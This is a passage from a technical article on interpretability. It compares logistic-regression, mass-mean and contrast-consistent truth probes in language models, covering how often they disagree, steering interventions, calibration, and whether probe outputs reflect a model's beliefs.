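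Among probes trained on Llama-2-7B using the science questions without premises, the best LR probe was 93 per cent accurate, the best MM probe 89 per cent and the best CCS probe 71 per cent. The LR and MM probes must therefore have disagreed on between 4 and 18 per cent of questions. But the LR probe came from layer 16 and the other two from layer 19, so its disagreements with them may partly reflect the difference between layers. The table gives the lowest and highest possible rates of disagreement for pairs of probes from the same layer of Llama-2-7B.

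| Dataset and training text | Layer | Probes and accuracies | Minimum disagreement | If errors are independent | Maximum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, without premises | 19 | MM 89%, CCS 71% | 18% | 34% | 40% |
| Science, with premises | 14 | MM 89%, CCS 89% | 0% | 20% | 22% |
| Pictures, with premises | 15 | LR 93%, MM 91% | 2% | 15% | 16% |
| Pictures, with premises | 15 | LR 93%, CCS 88% | 5% | 17% | 19% |
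| Pictures, with premises | 15 | MM 91%, CCS 88% | 3% | 19% | 21% |

The last three rows describe the same three probes. They disagreed with one another on between 5 and 28 per cent of the claims about pictures, or on 25 per cent if their errors were independent.

One CCS probe appears to have had the wrong sign. At layer 22, a CCS probe trained on science questions without premises was only 34 per cent accurate, while the MM probe at the same layer was 86 per cent accurate. The two must have disagreed on at least 52 per cent of the questions. Reversing every CCS verdict would raise its accuracy to 66 per cent and lower the minimum disagreement to 20 per cent, so the wrong sign could account for much of the disagreement.

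Schouten and colleagues also introduced contrast-consistent reflection (CCR), a variant of CCS that looks for a boundary across which the two halves of a pair are mirror images, not just equally far from it. On science questions without premises, the best CCR probe was 63 per cent accurate in Llama-2-7B but 94 per cent in Llama-2-13B, where LR reached 93 per cent and MM 94 per cent. So the gap between supervised and unsupervised probes can depend heavily on the model.

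Other published accuracies put similarly wide limits on disagreement. In Burns and colleagues' 2022 experiments, LR averaged 83.7 per cent accuracy and CCS 71.2 per cent, so they disagreed on 12.5 to 45.1 per cent of questions. If both classes count equally, the best balanced accuracies for the instruction conflicts in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) imply that MM and LR disagreed on 11 to 27 per cent of cases, and LR and corrected MM on 5 to 11 per cent.

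### Agreement beyond chance

Two probes can agree often just because both are usually right. To correct for this, one can use a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa therefore depends on how one defines chance. The usual definition considers only how often each probe labels statements true or false. Suppose two probes are 95 and 93 per cent accurate, agree on 95 per cent of statements, and each label half of the statements true. They would agree on 50 per cent by chance, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.90.

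A stricter definition takes their accuracies into account. With independent errors, the probes would agree on 0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.07 = 88.7 per cent of statements, so kappa is 0.063 / 0.113 = 0.56. This version measures how far the probes make the same mistakes. Here both are wrong on 3.5 per cent of statements, ten times as many as if their errors were independent. (This kappa can't reach 1 when the accuracies differ. The maximum in this example is 0.82.)

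Farquhar and colleagues used the stricter definition of chance when they compared CCS with PCA, which ignores consistency. In every case, averaged over ten CCS runs, the two methods agreed more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

However, two methods can agree more often than independent errors would predict just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose both methods always get the easy half of the questions right, and each gets 60 per cent of the hard half right. Each is then 80 per cent accurate overall, and independence predicts agreement on 68 per cent of questions. But they agree on 76 per cent, even if their errors on the hard questions are unrelated. Farquhar and colleagues' result therefore doesn't prove on its own that CCS and PCA detect the same feature.

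Comparing observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent errors is more informative when both methods have low accuracy. For example, two probes that both follow Alice's randomly chosen opinion about film reviews are each 50 per cent accurate on sentiment. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 50 per cent of the reviews, but they agree on all of them.

Two runs of CCS can also disagree with each other. In the experiment where Alice gave wrong answers about companies, nearly half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla-70B matched her answers, while the rest gave the correct topic. Two runs chosen at random therefore have about a 50 per cent chance of differing in this way. Such a pair gives opposite verdicts on most company texts, which made up half of the test set. On average, two runs could disagree on about a quarter of the texts for this reason alone. A disagreement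 between LR and a single CCS run may therefore be due more to the random starting weights than to the difference between the methods.

### From correlated scores to opposite verdicts

The correlation between two probes' scores gives another estimate of how often they disagree. If the scores are jointly normal, have a correlation of r, and average zero with the threshold also at zero, then

disagreement rate = arccos(r) / π

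To see why, we can plot each statement by its two scores and stretch the plot until the cloud of points is round. Each probe's boundary becomes a line through the centre, and the angle between the lines is arccos(r). The verdicts differ for points in the two opposite wedges between the lines, which together cover arccos(r)/π of the circle.

| Correlation between scores | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|
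| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% |

Two probes with a correlation of r = 0.9 still give opposite verdicts on about one statement in seven. This formula also works with the covariance-weighted cosine, which equals r, but not with the plain cosine.

The probes disagree mostly about borderline statements. If two probes' scores have a correlation of 0.9, a statement that scores 0.1 standard deviations above the threshold on one probe has a 42 per cent chance of scoring below it on the other. At 0.5 standard deviations the chance is 15 per cent, and at one standard deviation it is 2 per cent.

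The formula also assumes that both thresholds are at the mean. If two probes have identical directions (r = 1), but one has its threshold at the mean and the other 0.2 standard deviations away, they still disagree on about 8 per cent of statements. Centring the probes on different test sets could easily produce such a shift.

The formula can be badly wrong when true and false statements form separate clusters. In the example with 20 coordinates that each contain the same truth signal, the scores of any two single-coordinate probes have a correlation of 0.8. The formula predicts that they disagree on 20 per cent of statements, but they disagree on only about 4 per cent, because few statements are near either threshold. In the famous-cities example, where the clusters overlap heavily, the correlation of 0.56 over all statements gives a prediction of 31 per cent, close to the actual 29 per cent.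 For well-separated clusters, the rate has to be calculated separately for true and false statements, using the correlation within each class and each class's distance from the thresholds.

### Negated statements

Probes can also disagree about statements that are far from borderline. For example, a probe trained only on affirmative sentences may get nearly every negated sentence wrong.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained an LR probe on each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using affirmative sentences such as "The city of Boston is in the United States". By layer 8, the probe ranked new sentences of this kind almost perfectly. But on negated sentences, such as "The city of Boston is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. Probes from the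 middle layers ranked the negated sentences well.

Poulis and colleagues explain this with two directions that Bürger and colleagues had identified. True statements score higher than false ones along the general direction, whether or not the statements are negated, while negation reverses the order along the other. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38 per cent of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 9 per cent. At layer 12 each explained about 33 per cent, and in the middle layers the general direction dominated.

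Poulis and colleagues tested only LR, but the training objectives suggest how the other methods would behave. Suppose the reversing direction represents a close association between the city and the country. An LR or MM probe trained on affirmative sentences can use this association to detect truth. A linear CCS probe trained on pairs of affirmative and negated sentences cannot, because "Toronto is in Canada" and "Toronto is not in Canada" contain the same association. Both sentences would get about the same probability, but the consistency loss requires their probabilities to sum to one.

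If CCS finds truth, it will disagree with the LR probe about most negated sentences in the early layers. (CCS doesn't always find truth. Levinstein and Herrmann's nonlinear CCS probes detected negation itself.) This disagreement would come from the training data, so it should shrink if LR and MM were also trained on negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city sentences to the training data improved accuracy mainly on negated sentences about Spanish words.

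### Statements in context

The text before a statement can make it more or less likely to be true. Schouten and colleagues measured the premise effect, which they defined as the probability a probe assigns to an answer after an affirmed premise, minus the probability it assigns to it without one. For comparison, they replaced the premises with random letters or unrelated statements, neither of which should change the probability.

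The table shows the most accurate probe of each kind for the science questions in Llama-2-7B. The last two columns give the change caused by irrelevant premises divided by the premise effect, so a value of 1 means an irrelevant premise changed the probability as much as a relevant one.

| Training text | Probe and layer | Mean probability, supported answers | Mean probability, contradicted answers | Effect of random letters | Effect of unrelated premises |
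|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without premises | LR, 16 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Without premises | MM, 19 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Without premises | CCS, 19 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| With premises | LR, 18 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| With premises | MM, 14 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| With premises | CCS, 28 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Among the probes trained without premises, LR separated supported from contradicted answers by 54 percentage points on average, MM by 40 and CCS by only 16. The probes had equal variance on questions without premises, so a difference in overall confidence there doesn't explain these gaps. Because the average CCS probabilities are so close to 0.5, a small change can reverse a CCS verdict much more easily than an LR or MM verdict.

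Training with premises made the probes much more alike. The separations became 82, 70 and 71 points, and irrelevant premises had about half the effect of relevant ones with every method. Much of the original difference between the methods therefore came from testing the probes on a kind of text they hadn't been trained on.

Premises labeled "incorrect" in the prompt are harder to interpret. If the model uses the label, a supporting premise labeled incorrect shouldn't make the answer more likely. If the model instead uses its own estimate of whether the premise is true, the label should make no difference. Schouten and colleagues calculated an error score for each assumption, again as a multiple of the premise effect.

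When trained without premises, LR fitted the face-value assumption much better than the other assumption, with errors of 0.21 and 1.36. MM was similar, at 0.20 and 1.28, but CCS fitted both about equally badly, at 0.79 and 0.91. After training with premises, all three fitted the face-value assumption much better, with errors of 0.08 or less. Someone using only the CCS probe trained without premises might have drawn a different conclusion about how the model handles rejected premises. These errors are averages, so they don't show which individual answers received opposite verdicts.

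More recent work suggests why probes trained without context can fail when context is present. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for a false completion from the activation for a true one, both with and without context. The two resulting directions were almost perpendicular in the early layers. They became more similar in the middle layers but never identical, and in some cases moved apart again in later layers. Context that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the direction more than context that agreed with it.

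Adarsh and colleagues didn't compare LR, MM and CCS. But if adding context rotates the truth direction, each probe's result depends on how much its direction overlaps with the new one. Probes that agree on isolated statements can therefore disagree on the same statements in a longer passage, especially if the passage contradicts what the model learned in training.

### New topics and new wording

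Probes can agree more on unfamiliar topics even as accuracy falls. This happens in the famous-cities example on the new topic with a different nuisance feature, where LR accuracy falls from 95 to 61 per cent and MM accuracy stays at 70 per cent.

| | Topic like the training data | New topic |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores within a class | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Verdicts differ | 29% | 10% |
| Both probes wrong | 3% | 29% |

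The disagreement rate drops because both sets of scores now mostly reflect the same nuisance feature. Someone who used disagreement as a warning sign would get fewer warnings on the topic where both probes are wrong ten times as often.

A real change of topic can also reverse the methods' ranking, as it did when Bajwa and Poesio tested their deception probes on role-playing responses.

The difficulty of a topic also matters, because it can determine which layer a probe needs. Poulis and colleagues found that LR could detect the truth of simple facts about cities in early to middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For arithmetic, and for statements that require counting how many of five cities are in a country, probes were accurate only in later layers. A comparison at a fixed layer may therefore compare two good probes on one topic and two nearly useless ones on another. Two probes with 50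 per cent accuracy can disagree on none of the statements, all of them, or any share in between.

When Poulis and colleagues added "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, LR probes trained on the bare statements didn't transfer well to the resulting activations. Researchers often train CCS on questions with answers and MM on bare statements, so some apparent disagreements between the methods may come from this difference in wording.

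### Statements that are neither true nor false

All three probes have to classify every statement as true or false, even if it is neither or the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that probes need a third category. They propose a threshold above one half, such as 0.8. A statement counts as true if the model's knowledge gives it at least that probability, and as false if its negation does. If neither reaches the threshold, the statement belongs to the third category.

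This category includes true or false statements about facts the model hasn't learned. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but the model may not have learned anything either way. Labelling such a statement "false" in the training data for LR or MM trains the probe on what the researcher knows, which may differ from what the model represents.

CCS trains without labels, but its loss penalises the natural response to a statement without a truth value, which is to give both the statement and its negation a low probability, since neither is true. If a probe gives each a probability of 0.1, the consistency loss is (0.1 − 0.9)² = 0.64 and the confidence loss is 0.01. If it instead gives one 0.9 and the other 0.1, the total loss is only 0.01. Training therefore favours a confident answer even when the statement is neither true nor false.

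Probes that agree on ordinary statements can disagree often on statements without a truth value. If these statements lie halfway between the true and false ones, with the same spread as each class, their scores average zero. If the scores are also normally distributed, the arccos formula applies exactly with the correlation within a class.

In the famous-cities example, that correlation is 0.33, so LR and MM would disagree on 39 per cent of statements without a truth value, compared with 29 per cent of true and false statements. The difference is far larger in the example with 20 coordinates, where two single-coordinate probes disagree on about 4 per cent of true and false statements but, because their within-class correlation is zero, would disagree on 50 per cent of statements without a truth value. Probes that agree closely on a labelled test set can therefore agree only at chance level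 on statements outside it.

Real statements without a truth value may not lie halfway between true and false ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad studied 16 models and concluded that such statements have a third kind of signal, distinct from those for true and false. In the famous-cities example, if these statements were centred on (0, 2) instead of (0, 0), LR would classify 99 per cent of them as false, while MM would still classify half as true.

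Ordinary accuracy comparisons can't detect such differences because they need statements with a correct label. Marks and Tegmark took one of their test sets from a collection in which people labelled each claim true, false or neither, and kept only the claims labelled true or false without disagreement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built three datasets that include the third category and designed a probe, sAwMIL, that can assign statements to it. sAwMIL uses the activations at every token, while MM usually uses those at only one. sAwMIL also uses a statistical procedure called conformal prediction to measure the uncertainty of its classifications.

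### Models trained to answer wrongly

Probes can also disagree when a model gives wrong answers in some contexts. In the 2023 experiments by Mallen and colleagues, CCS did worse than LR on Bob's hard questions even when both used paired inputs, so the two must have scored some of those questions differently. But the paper reports results as shares of the gap between a floor and a ceiling rather than as accuracies, so they don't show how often the two probes disagreed.

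Differences in training data can make probes disagree even more sharply than differences in method. In 2026, Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B that classified conversations with allies identically but ranked conversations with rivals in nearly opposite orders.

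## Which of the directions does the model's own output depend on?

When Marks and Tegmark shifted a model's activations along each probe's direction, the mass-mean direction usually changed the model's answers most, even though the probes classified the test statements about equally well. The difference in effect was large in LLaMA-2-13B and smaller in LLaMA-2-70B. The mass-mean direction is therefore the best candidate of the three for one the model uses, but shifting activations along it also changes every other feature that differs on average between the true and false training statements.

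### The intervention test

A probe can be accurate even if the model's later layers don't use the information it reads from the activations. To test whether they do, Marks and Tegmark changed activations while the model was running. Each prompt contained two labelled examples, such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'. This statement is: TRUE", followed by a new statement about a Spanish word and the words "This statement is:".

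They added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of the new statement, where they had found information about truth in their patching experiment. If the model represents truth along that direction, this should make it label a false statement TRUE. They also subtracted the direction from true statements to see whether the model would label them FALSE. The probes were trained on sentences about cities or comparisons of numbers, so Spanish vocabulary was a new topic.

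The normalised indirect effect (NIE) measures the result. Let D be the model's probability of answering TRUE minus its probability of answering FALSE, averaged over a group of statements. For false statements,

NIE = (D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An NIE of 0 means the shift had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means it made the model label false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. Suppose D is 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones. A shift that raises the −0.4 to 0.45 has an NIE of 0.85. A shift that raises it only to −0.07 has an NIE of 0.33, and the model's output still favours FALSE on average.

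The size of the shift matters too, because a large push can disrupt the output whatever its direction. Marks and Tegmark scaled each shift so that, by the probe's own score, it would turn the average false training statement into the average true one. For a probe with direction w, this gives

shift = [(w·θ) / (w·w)] w

where θ is the mean difference. The shift is the part of θ that lies along w, so its length is the length of θ multiplied by the cosine between the two. An MM probe shifts the activations by the whole of θ, and any other probe shifts them by less.

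### Results for the three probes

The table gives the NIE for each training set, probe and model.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | LR | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | MM | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | LR | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | MM | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
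| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | LR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | MM | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | LR | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | MM | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | LR | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
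| Likely and unlikely text | MM | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

With the last two rows excluded, MM had the largest effect in 14 of the 16 comparisons. Both exceptions were in the 70-billion-parameter model, when the intervention aimed to make it treat true statements as false. Every method switched the model's output almost completely in that case, which left little room for measurable differences between them.

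The two model sizes are also not fully comparable. In the larger model, patching found information about truth at the end of sentences about cities but not at the end of sentences about Spanish words, so the shifts may have missed some of the activations that the model's answers depended on.

More accurate probes did not always have a larger effect on the model's output. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on Spanish vocabulary, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it reduced the mass-mean probe's false-to-true effect from 0.71 to 0.26.

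### Does the scaling favour mass-mean probing?

In the famous-cities example, the MM shift is (2, 0) and the LR shift is (1.32, −0.95), which is 19 per cent shorter. If the later layers read truth from the first dimension alone, the LR shift has 66 per cent of the MM shift's effect. If they use the same weights as the LR probe, which cancel out fame, the two shifts have the same effect, because they are scaled to have equal LR scores.

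A large lead for MM is therefore evidence that the model doesn't read truth in the way the LR probe does. But a high NIE for MM is weak evidence about how the model does read it. Adding θ moves the average false activation exactly onto the average true one, so if the later layers were linear, it would produce a full switch whatever direction they used. (This applies to statements like the training data. Because Marks and Tegmark tested on another topic, their results also suggest that the mean difference for cities resembles the one for Spanish words.)

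Two other studies scaled the shifts differently, and MM still did better. Schouten and colleagues shifted the premises in the school science questions, in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, and gave every shift the length of the mean difference. When they moved a premise labelled "correct" backwards along a probe's direction, supported answers became less probable and contradicted answers more probable, as they should if the model treated the premise as less credible. LR had a smaller effect than MM and CCR, the variant of CCS. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points in the probability of supported answers.

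However, the experiment scored each answer with the same direction it had used to move the premise. LR's smaller effect could mean that its direction moved the premise less effectively, or that the LR probe was less sensitive to the resulting change in the answer. The experiment also didn't measure what the model would have written.

Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at an equal side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences. In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, they tested directions ranging from plain MM to one close to the covariance-corrected MM direction. On TruthfulQA, the direction that best distinguished true answers from false ones had only 21 to 64 per cent of plain MM's effect on the model's preference for the true answer. They calculated these directions from a formula and did not train LR, so the result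 applies to LR only to the extent that the two methods find similar directions.

The gap varied by concept. For sentiment, the best probe's effect was 99 to 111 per cent of plain MM's, although the probe and steering tests used different texts.

### Why a good classifier can be a poor lever

A direction that separates the two classes well does not necessarily change what the later layers compute when activations are shifted along it. A shift along the logistic-regression (LR) direction also changes the dimensions that LR uses only to cancel nuisance features, and those changes may not affect the model's answer.

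Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, divide the effect of a small push into three factors and multiply them together:

effect = capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much a push along the direction changes the output. Responsiveness depends on the prompt, and is low if the words that express the concept have almost no probability or already have nearly all of it. Alignment is the correlation between the changes in the output and the words that express the concept. Negative alignment means the push suppresses the concept.

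They measured these factors for 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Sensitivity to a push was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1 per cent of the dimensions. Mass-mean directions had 90 per cent more capacity than random directions, while those of trained linear classifiers had only 38 per cent more. The classifiers had evidently learned to use differences that mostly have little effect on the model's output.

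Shafran and Geva then trained classifiers that could use only the 128 directions with the most capacity. Median accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, but median performance at steering (adding a direction to the activations to change what the model writes) improved by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model. Much of what made the original classifiers poor at steering was therefore unnecessary for accurate detection.

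The best steering direction also varies with the text. When Shafran and Geva calculated it separately for the same concept in different contexts, the directions had a cosine similarity below 0.2 in most of the models. A direction taken from one context had at most 40 per cent of the alignment that the best direction had in another. An NIE measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for others. Marks and Tegmark's prompt was favourable for steering, since its two labelled examples presumably make TRUE and FALSE by far the most likely next words.

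### When the mean difference also fails

MM directions can also work poorly for steering a model's output. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B-it about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and about real ones. The MM direction separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.000). But when the researchers added it to the activations to make the model refuse questions about invented things, the model refused less often and made up more answers.

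They built a second direction from the model's output weights for words that begin a refusal. Its cosine with the MM direction was −0.06, close to chance. They also built another detector from the output weights for words that begin cautious and confident answers. When they tilted this detector 15 degrees towards the refusal direction and added the result, refusals rose from 13 to 60 per cent on 30 questions about subtly made-up things, such as fictitious treaties.

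Their samples were small, and the detectors distinguished real from invented things, not true from false statements. The test also measured refusals, whereas Marks and Tegmark measured the model's verdict on the statement itself, which is a more direct use of whatever the probe detects. A model's activations can encode that a name is unfamiliar even when the model outputs a guess, so a failure to cause refusals doesn't show that the detector misread the activations.

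*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers one explanation for such failures. It reports that a nonlinear probe could detect five kinds of factual concept in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, but that adding the mean difference had no effect on the output because it did not line up with the directions that the output layer converts into words.

The direction that detects a concept often has a small cosine with the direction used to steer it, but a small cosine doesn't predict whether steering will work. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports 12 cosines between probes for values such as social justice and the matching steering directions, all between 0.01 and 0.09. Galeone and colleagues found cosines of 0.12 to 0.20 between their word-based detection and refusal directions in four models. One of the four, Llama-3.2-1B, refused every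 question about an invented thing, while Gemma 2-2B-it usually made up an answer.

A direction that detects whether an answer is correct sometimes also affects the model's output. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a direction, learned from whether a model's answers were correct, that changed error rates by 10.9 percentage points when added to the activations. Adding random directions or directions perpendicular to it had no effect.

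### Is a direction that moves the output the model's representation of truth?

The last row of Marks and Tegmark's table is the hardest to reconcile with this inference. In LLaMA-2-13B, the mass-mean direction learned from their "likely" dataset, which contains no factual claims, had a false-to-true effect of 0.70. That is more than twice the effect of any logistic-regression or contrast-consistent direction learned from true and false statements. In LLaMA-2-70B, the corresponding "likely" direction had an effect of 0.68, slightly larger than the effects of three of the four mass-mean directions learned from true and false statements.

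Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because truth and text probability are so strongly correlated (0.95) for Spanish vocabulary. A direction for plausibility could therefore pass the test as well as a direction for truth. Repeating the intervention on negated sentences about Spanish words would be more informative, because negation changes the correlation to −0.89.

The likely-text result also fits the point about scaling, because a mass-mean shift can change the answer through any feature it includes. With the same likely and unlikely text, logistic regression had a false-to-true effect of only 0.05 in the smaller model.

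If shifting the activations along a direction changes the output, that shows only that the direction can influence the answer. The shift may put the activations in a state that ordinary text never produces, or the model may normally rely on something else as well. Deleting the direction and checking whether the model can still answer would test more directly whether the model depends on it. The deletion in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* tested only what new probes could read afterward.

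There is still good reason to think that some of these directions represent more than plausibility or a tendency to answer TRUE. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on bare statements, without asking the model for a verdict, so the probes are unlikely to have learned the model's preparation for saying TRUE. The experiment with premises is stronger evidence, because Schouten and colleagues found that supported and contradicted answers moved in opposite ways, as logic requires. A direction that only made the model more inclined to say "correct" should have moved both kinds of answer the same way.

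Such a representation can also help a model predict text if true statements in its training data tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on artificial text grouped in this way. The model first memorised individual facts, then learned over a longer period to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of later words. They found a similar pattern in experiments with pretrained language models.

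The evidence that something in the mean difference affects the model's output is stronger than the evidence that this something is truth. A weak effect also doesn't rule out LR or CCS as a way of reading the model. If a probe combines several dimensions to cancel noise, its score can closely track the model's representation of truth even though shifting activations along those dimensions barely changes the answer.

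## Can a probe's output be read as the model's degree of belief when other probes disagree?

Nobody has yet shown that a truth probe's probability equals the model's degree of belief, and disagreement between probes complicates that reading in two ways. If one probe gives a statement a probability of 0.3 and another gives it 0.8, the first classifies it as false and the second as true, so at least one of them is wrong. If they give it 0.6 and 0.95, both classify it as true and differ only in confidence. This can happen even when two probes have the same direction, because a probe's confidence depends on the length of its weight vector.

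### How each method sets its confidence

Suppose a statement scores 1 on some probe, which gives a probability of σ(1) = 0.73. Doubling the probe's weights and bias raises the score to 2 and the probability to 0.88, but it doesn't change the probe's direction, the ranking of statements or any true-or-false classification. Halving the original values would give 0.62, and multiplying them by ten would give 0.99995. The language model's activation is the same in every case, so these differences in probability come from the probe's scale and not from the model.

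The length of an LR probe's weight vector depends on the penalty. Suppose every true statement lies at 1 on a single dimension and every false one at −1, and the penalty is (λ/2)w². The probe then gives the true statements a probability of 0.84 if λ is 0.1 and 0.995 if λ is 0.001.

The length of the MM direction is the distance between the class means. If the data are centred and the classes are equally common, the average true statement scores half the square of that distance. Its probability of being true is then 0.62 for a distance of 1, 0.88 for a distance of 2 and 0.9997 for a distance of 4. MM ignores the spread within each class, so it can assign probabilities near 0 or 1 even when the classes overlap heavily. In the famous-cities example, it gives the average true statement a probability of 0.88, but its accuracy is only 70 per cent.

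The CCS confidence loss rewards longer weight vectors, so their length depends on when training stops and on any weight penalty. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that CCS probes were often badly overconfident on new questions. Their loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for everything. Removing the small weight penalty made the loss much worse.

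On these new questions, the probes often gave both halves of a contrast pair a high probability, or both a low one. If the two halves get 0.95 and 0.90, the averaged prediction is ½ (0.95 + 0.10) = 0.525. Someone who saw only the average might think the model was unsure, when the probe had given two contradictory answers a high probability of being true.

Schouten and colleagues removed these differences in scale by giving their probes equal variance. For example, if one probe outputs only 0.6 and 0.4 and another only 0.9 and 0.1, we could rescale both to output 0.75 and 0.25. But the common variance is a convention, and a larger one would have made every probe's outputs more extreme. The average probability of 0.78 that their LR probe gave to supported answers therefore doesn't mean that the model was 78 per cent confident in them.

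### What calibration can and can't fix

A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match how often statements are true, so that 70 per cent of the statements it gives a probability of 0.7 are true. To calibrate a probe with score s, researchers usually set aside some labelled statements and choose numbers a and c so that σ(a·s + c) best matches the labels. This replaces the arbitrary scale set by the weight vector's length with one based on how often statements are true.

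A calibrated probe's output estimates how often statements are true according to their human labels. Suppose a model represents every statement in a dataset as certainly true or certainly false, and is wrong about one in five statements in each group. If the probe reads these representations perfectly, calibration will change its outputs to 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. Those outputs are a good guide to whether the statements are true, but they reflect the model's error rate, not its certainty.

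The calibrated probability also depends on which statements the researcher chose. If half of them are true, a certain score might correspond to a probability of 0.5. If 90 per cent are true, but the scores for true and for false statements are each distributed as before, the same score corresponds to 0.9, even though the model hasn't changed.

Calibration doesn't make probes agree either. In the famous-cities example, plain MM gave one true statement about an obscure city a probability of 0.17, while ideal LR gave it 0.99. After calibration, MM gives it 0.39 and LR still gives it 0.99. Both probes are now perfectly calibrated, so 39 per cent of statements with that MM score are true, as are 99 per cent of those with that LR score. The LR probability is the better estimate of whether the statement is true because it uses more of the information in the activation, but it doesn't follow that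 the model's credence is 0.99.

Calibration can still make a probe more useful than the model's own answers. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared linear probes with the probabilities that two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, gave to the possible answers when asked directly. The probes on GPT-J were well calibrated on all three datasets, while the model's direct answers were reasonably calibrated on only one. But the models answered without being given any of the many labelled examples used to train the probes. After GPT2-XL was fine-tuned on the same kind of examples, its direct answers were more accurate than the probe on two of the three datasets.

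### One belief or several?

One view is that the model has a single credence in each statement, which probes measure imperfectly. Schouten and colleagues assume something like this when they treat the output of a "belief probe" as approximating the probability the model assigns to a statement. In favour of this view, small samples, different penalties and unbalanced training data can explain much of the disagreement between probes, and under ideal conditions LR and the corrected MM probe find the same direction. Disagreement between probes is therefore not enough reason to doubt that the model has a single credence.

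One can check a thermometer against something else, such as boiling water. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that bets can play this role for people's credences. Suppose someone who reports a credence of x will receive 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the statement is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. A person whose credence is 0.7 expects to receive 79 cents by reporting 0.7 but only 75 cents by reporting 0.9, so the payments give them a reason to report their exact credence. A language model can't receive the money, and it's unclear whether it would care about it, so researchers have no comparable way to check a probe's scale.

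The activations may instead contain several truth-like features, none with a better claim than the others to be the model's belief. If one probe detects whether a film review is positive and another detects what Alice thinks of it, they can disagree without either being wrong, and averaging their probabilities would describe neither feature. Farquhar and colleagues' theorems imply that a low CCS loss alone cannot rule this out. Roger similarly argues that his 20 perpendicular directions are all candidates for the model's beliefs, so an ordinary CCS probe may miss important information about those beliefs.

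Collin Burns replied that, for his purposes, directions are equivalent if they sort statements in roughly the same way, whereas Roger had counted only how many were geometrically different. When two groups of points are far apart in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different boundaries can separate them. Burns also thought the deletion experiment supported his view, because removing a single direction left nothing for any of the probes to detect. He suggested using CCS verdicts to divide statements into two groups and taking the difference between the groups' means, which would amount to MM with CCS labels.

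This reply is strong for sorting true statements from false ones but weaker for measuring credence, because probes that agree about clear cases can give very different probabilities to uncertain ones. In the earlier example with 20 coordinates, the single-coordinate probes rarely disagree about true and false statements. But suppose a statement lies halfway between the two groups, with a value of 0.25 in one coordinate and −0.25 in another. After calibration on true and false statements, the probe on the first coordinate gives it a probability of 0.88 and the probe on the second gives it 0.12.

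Combining all 20 coordinates doesn't help. The ideal classifier for the true and false statements would give about 70 per cent of such halfway statements a probability above 0.999 or below 0.001. It treats every statement as either true or false, so small random differences push the probability close to 0 or 1. Burns did not claim that the probes measure credence, and in the same reply he doubted that the models of the time had "beliefs" in any deep sense.

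### Standards for calling something a belief

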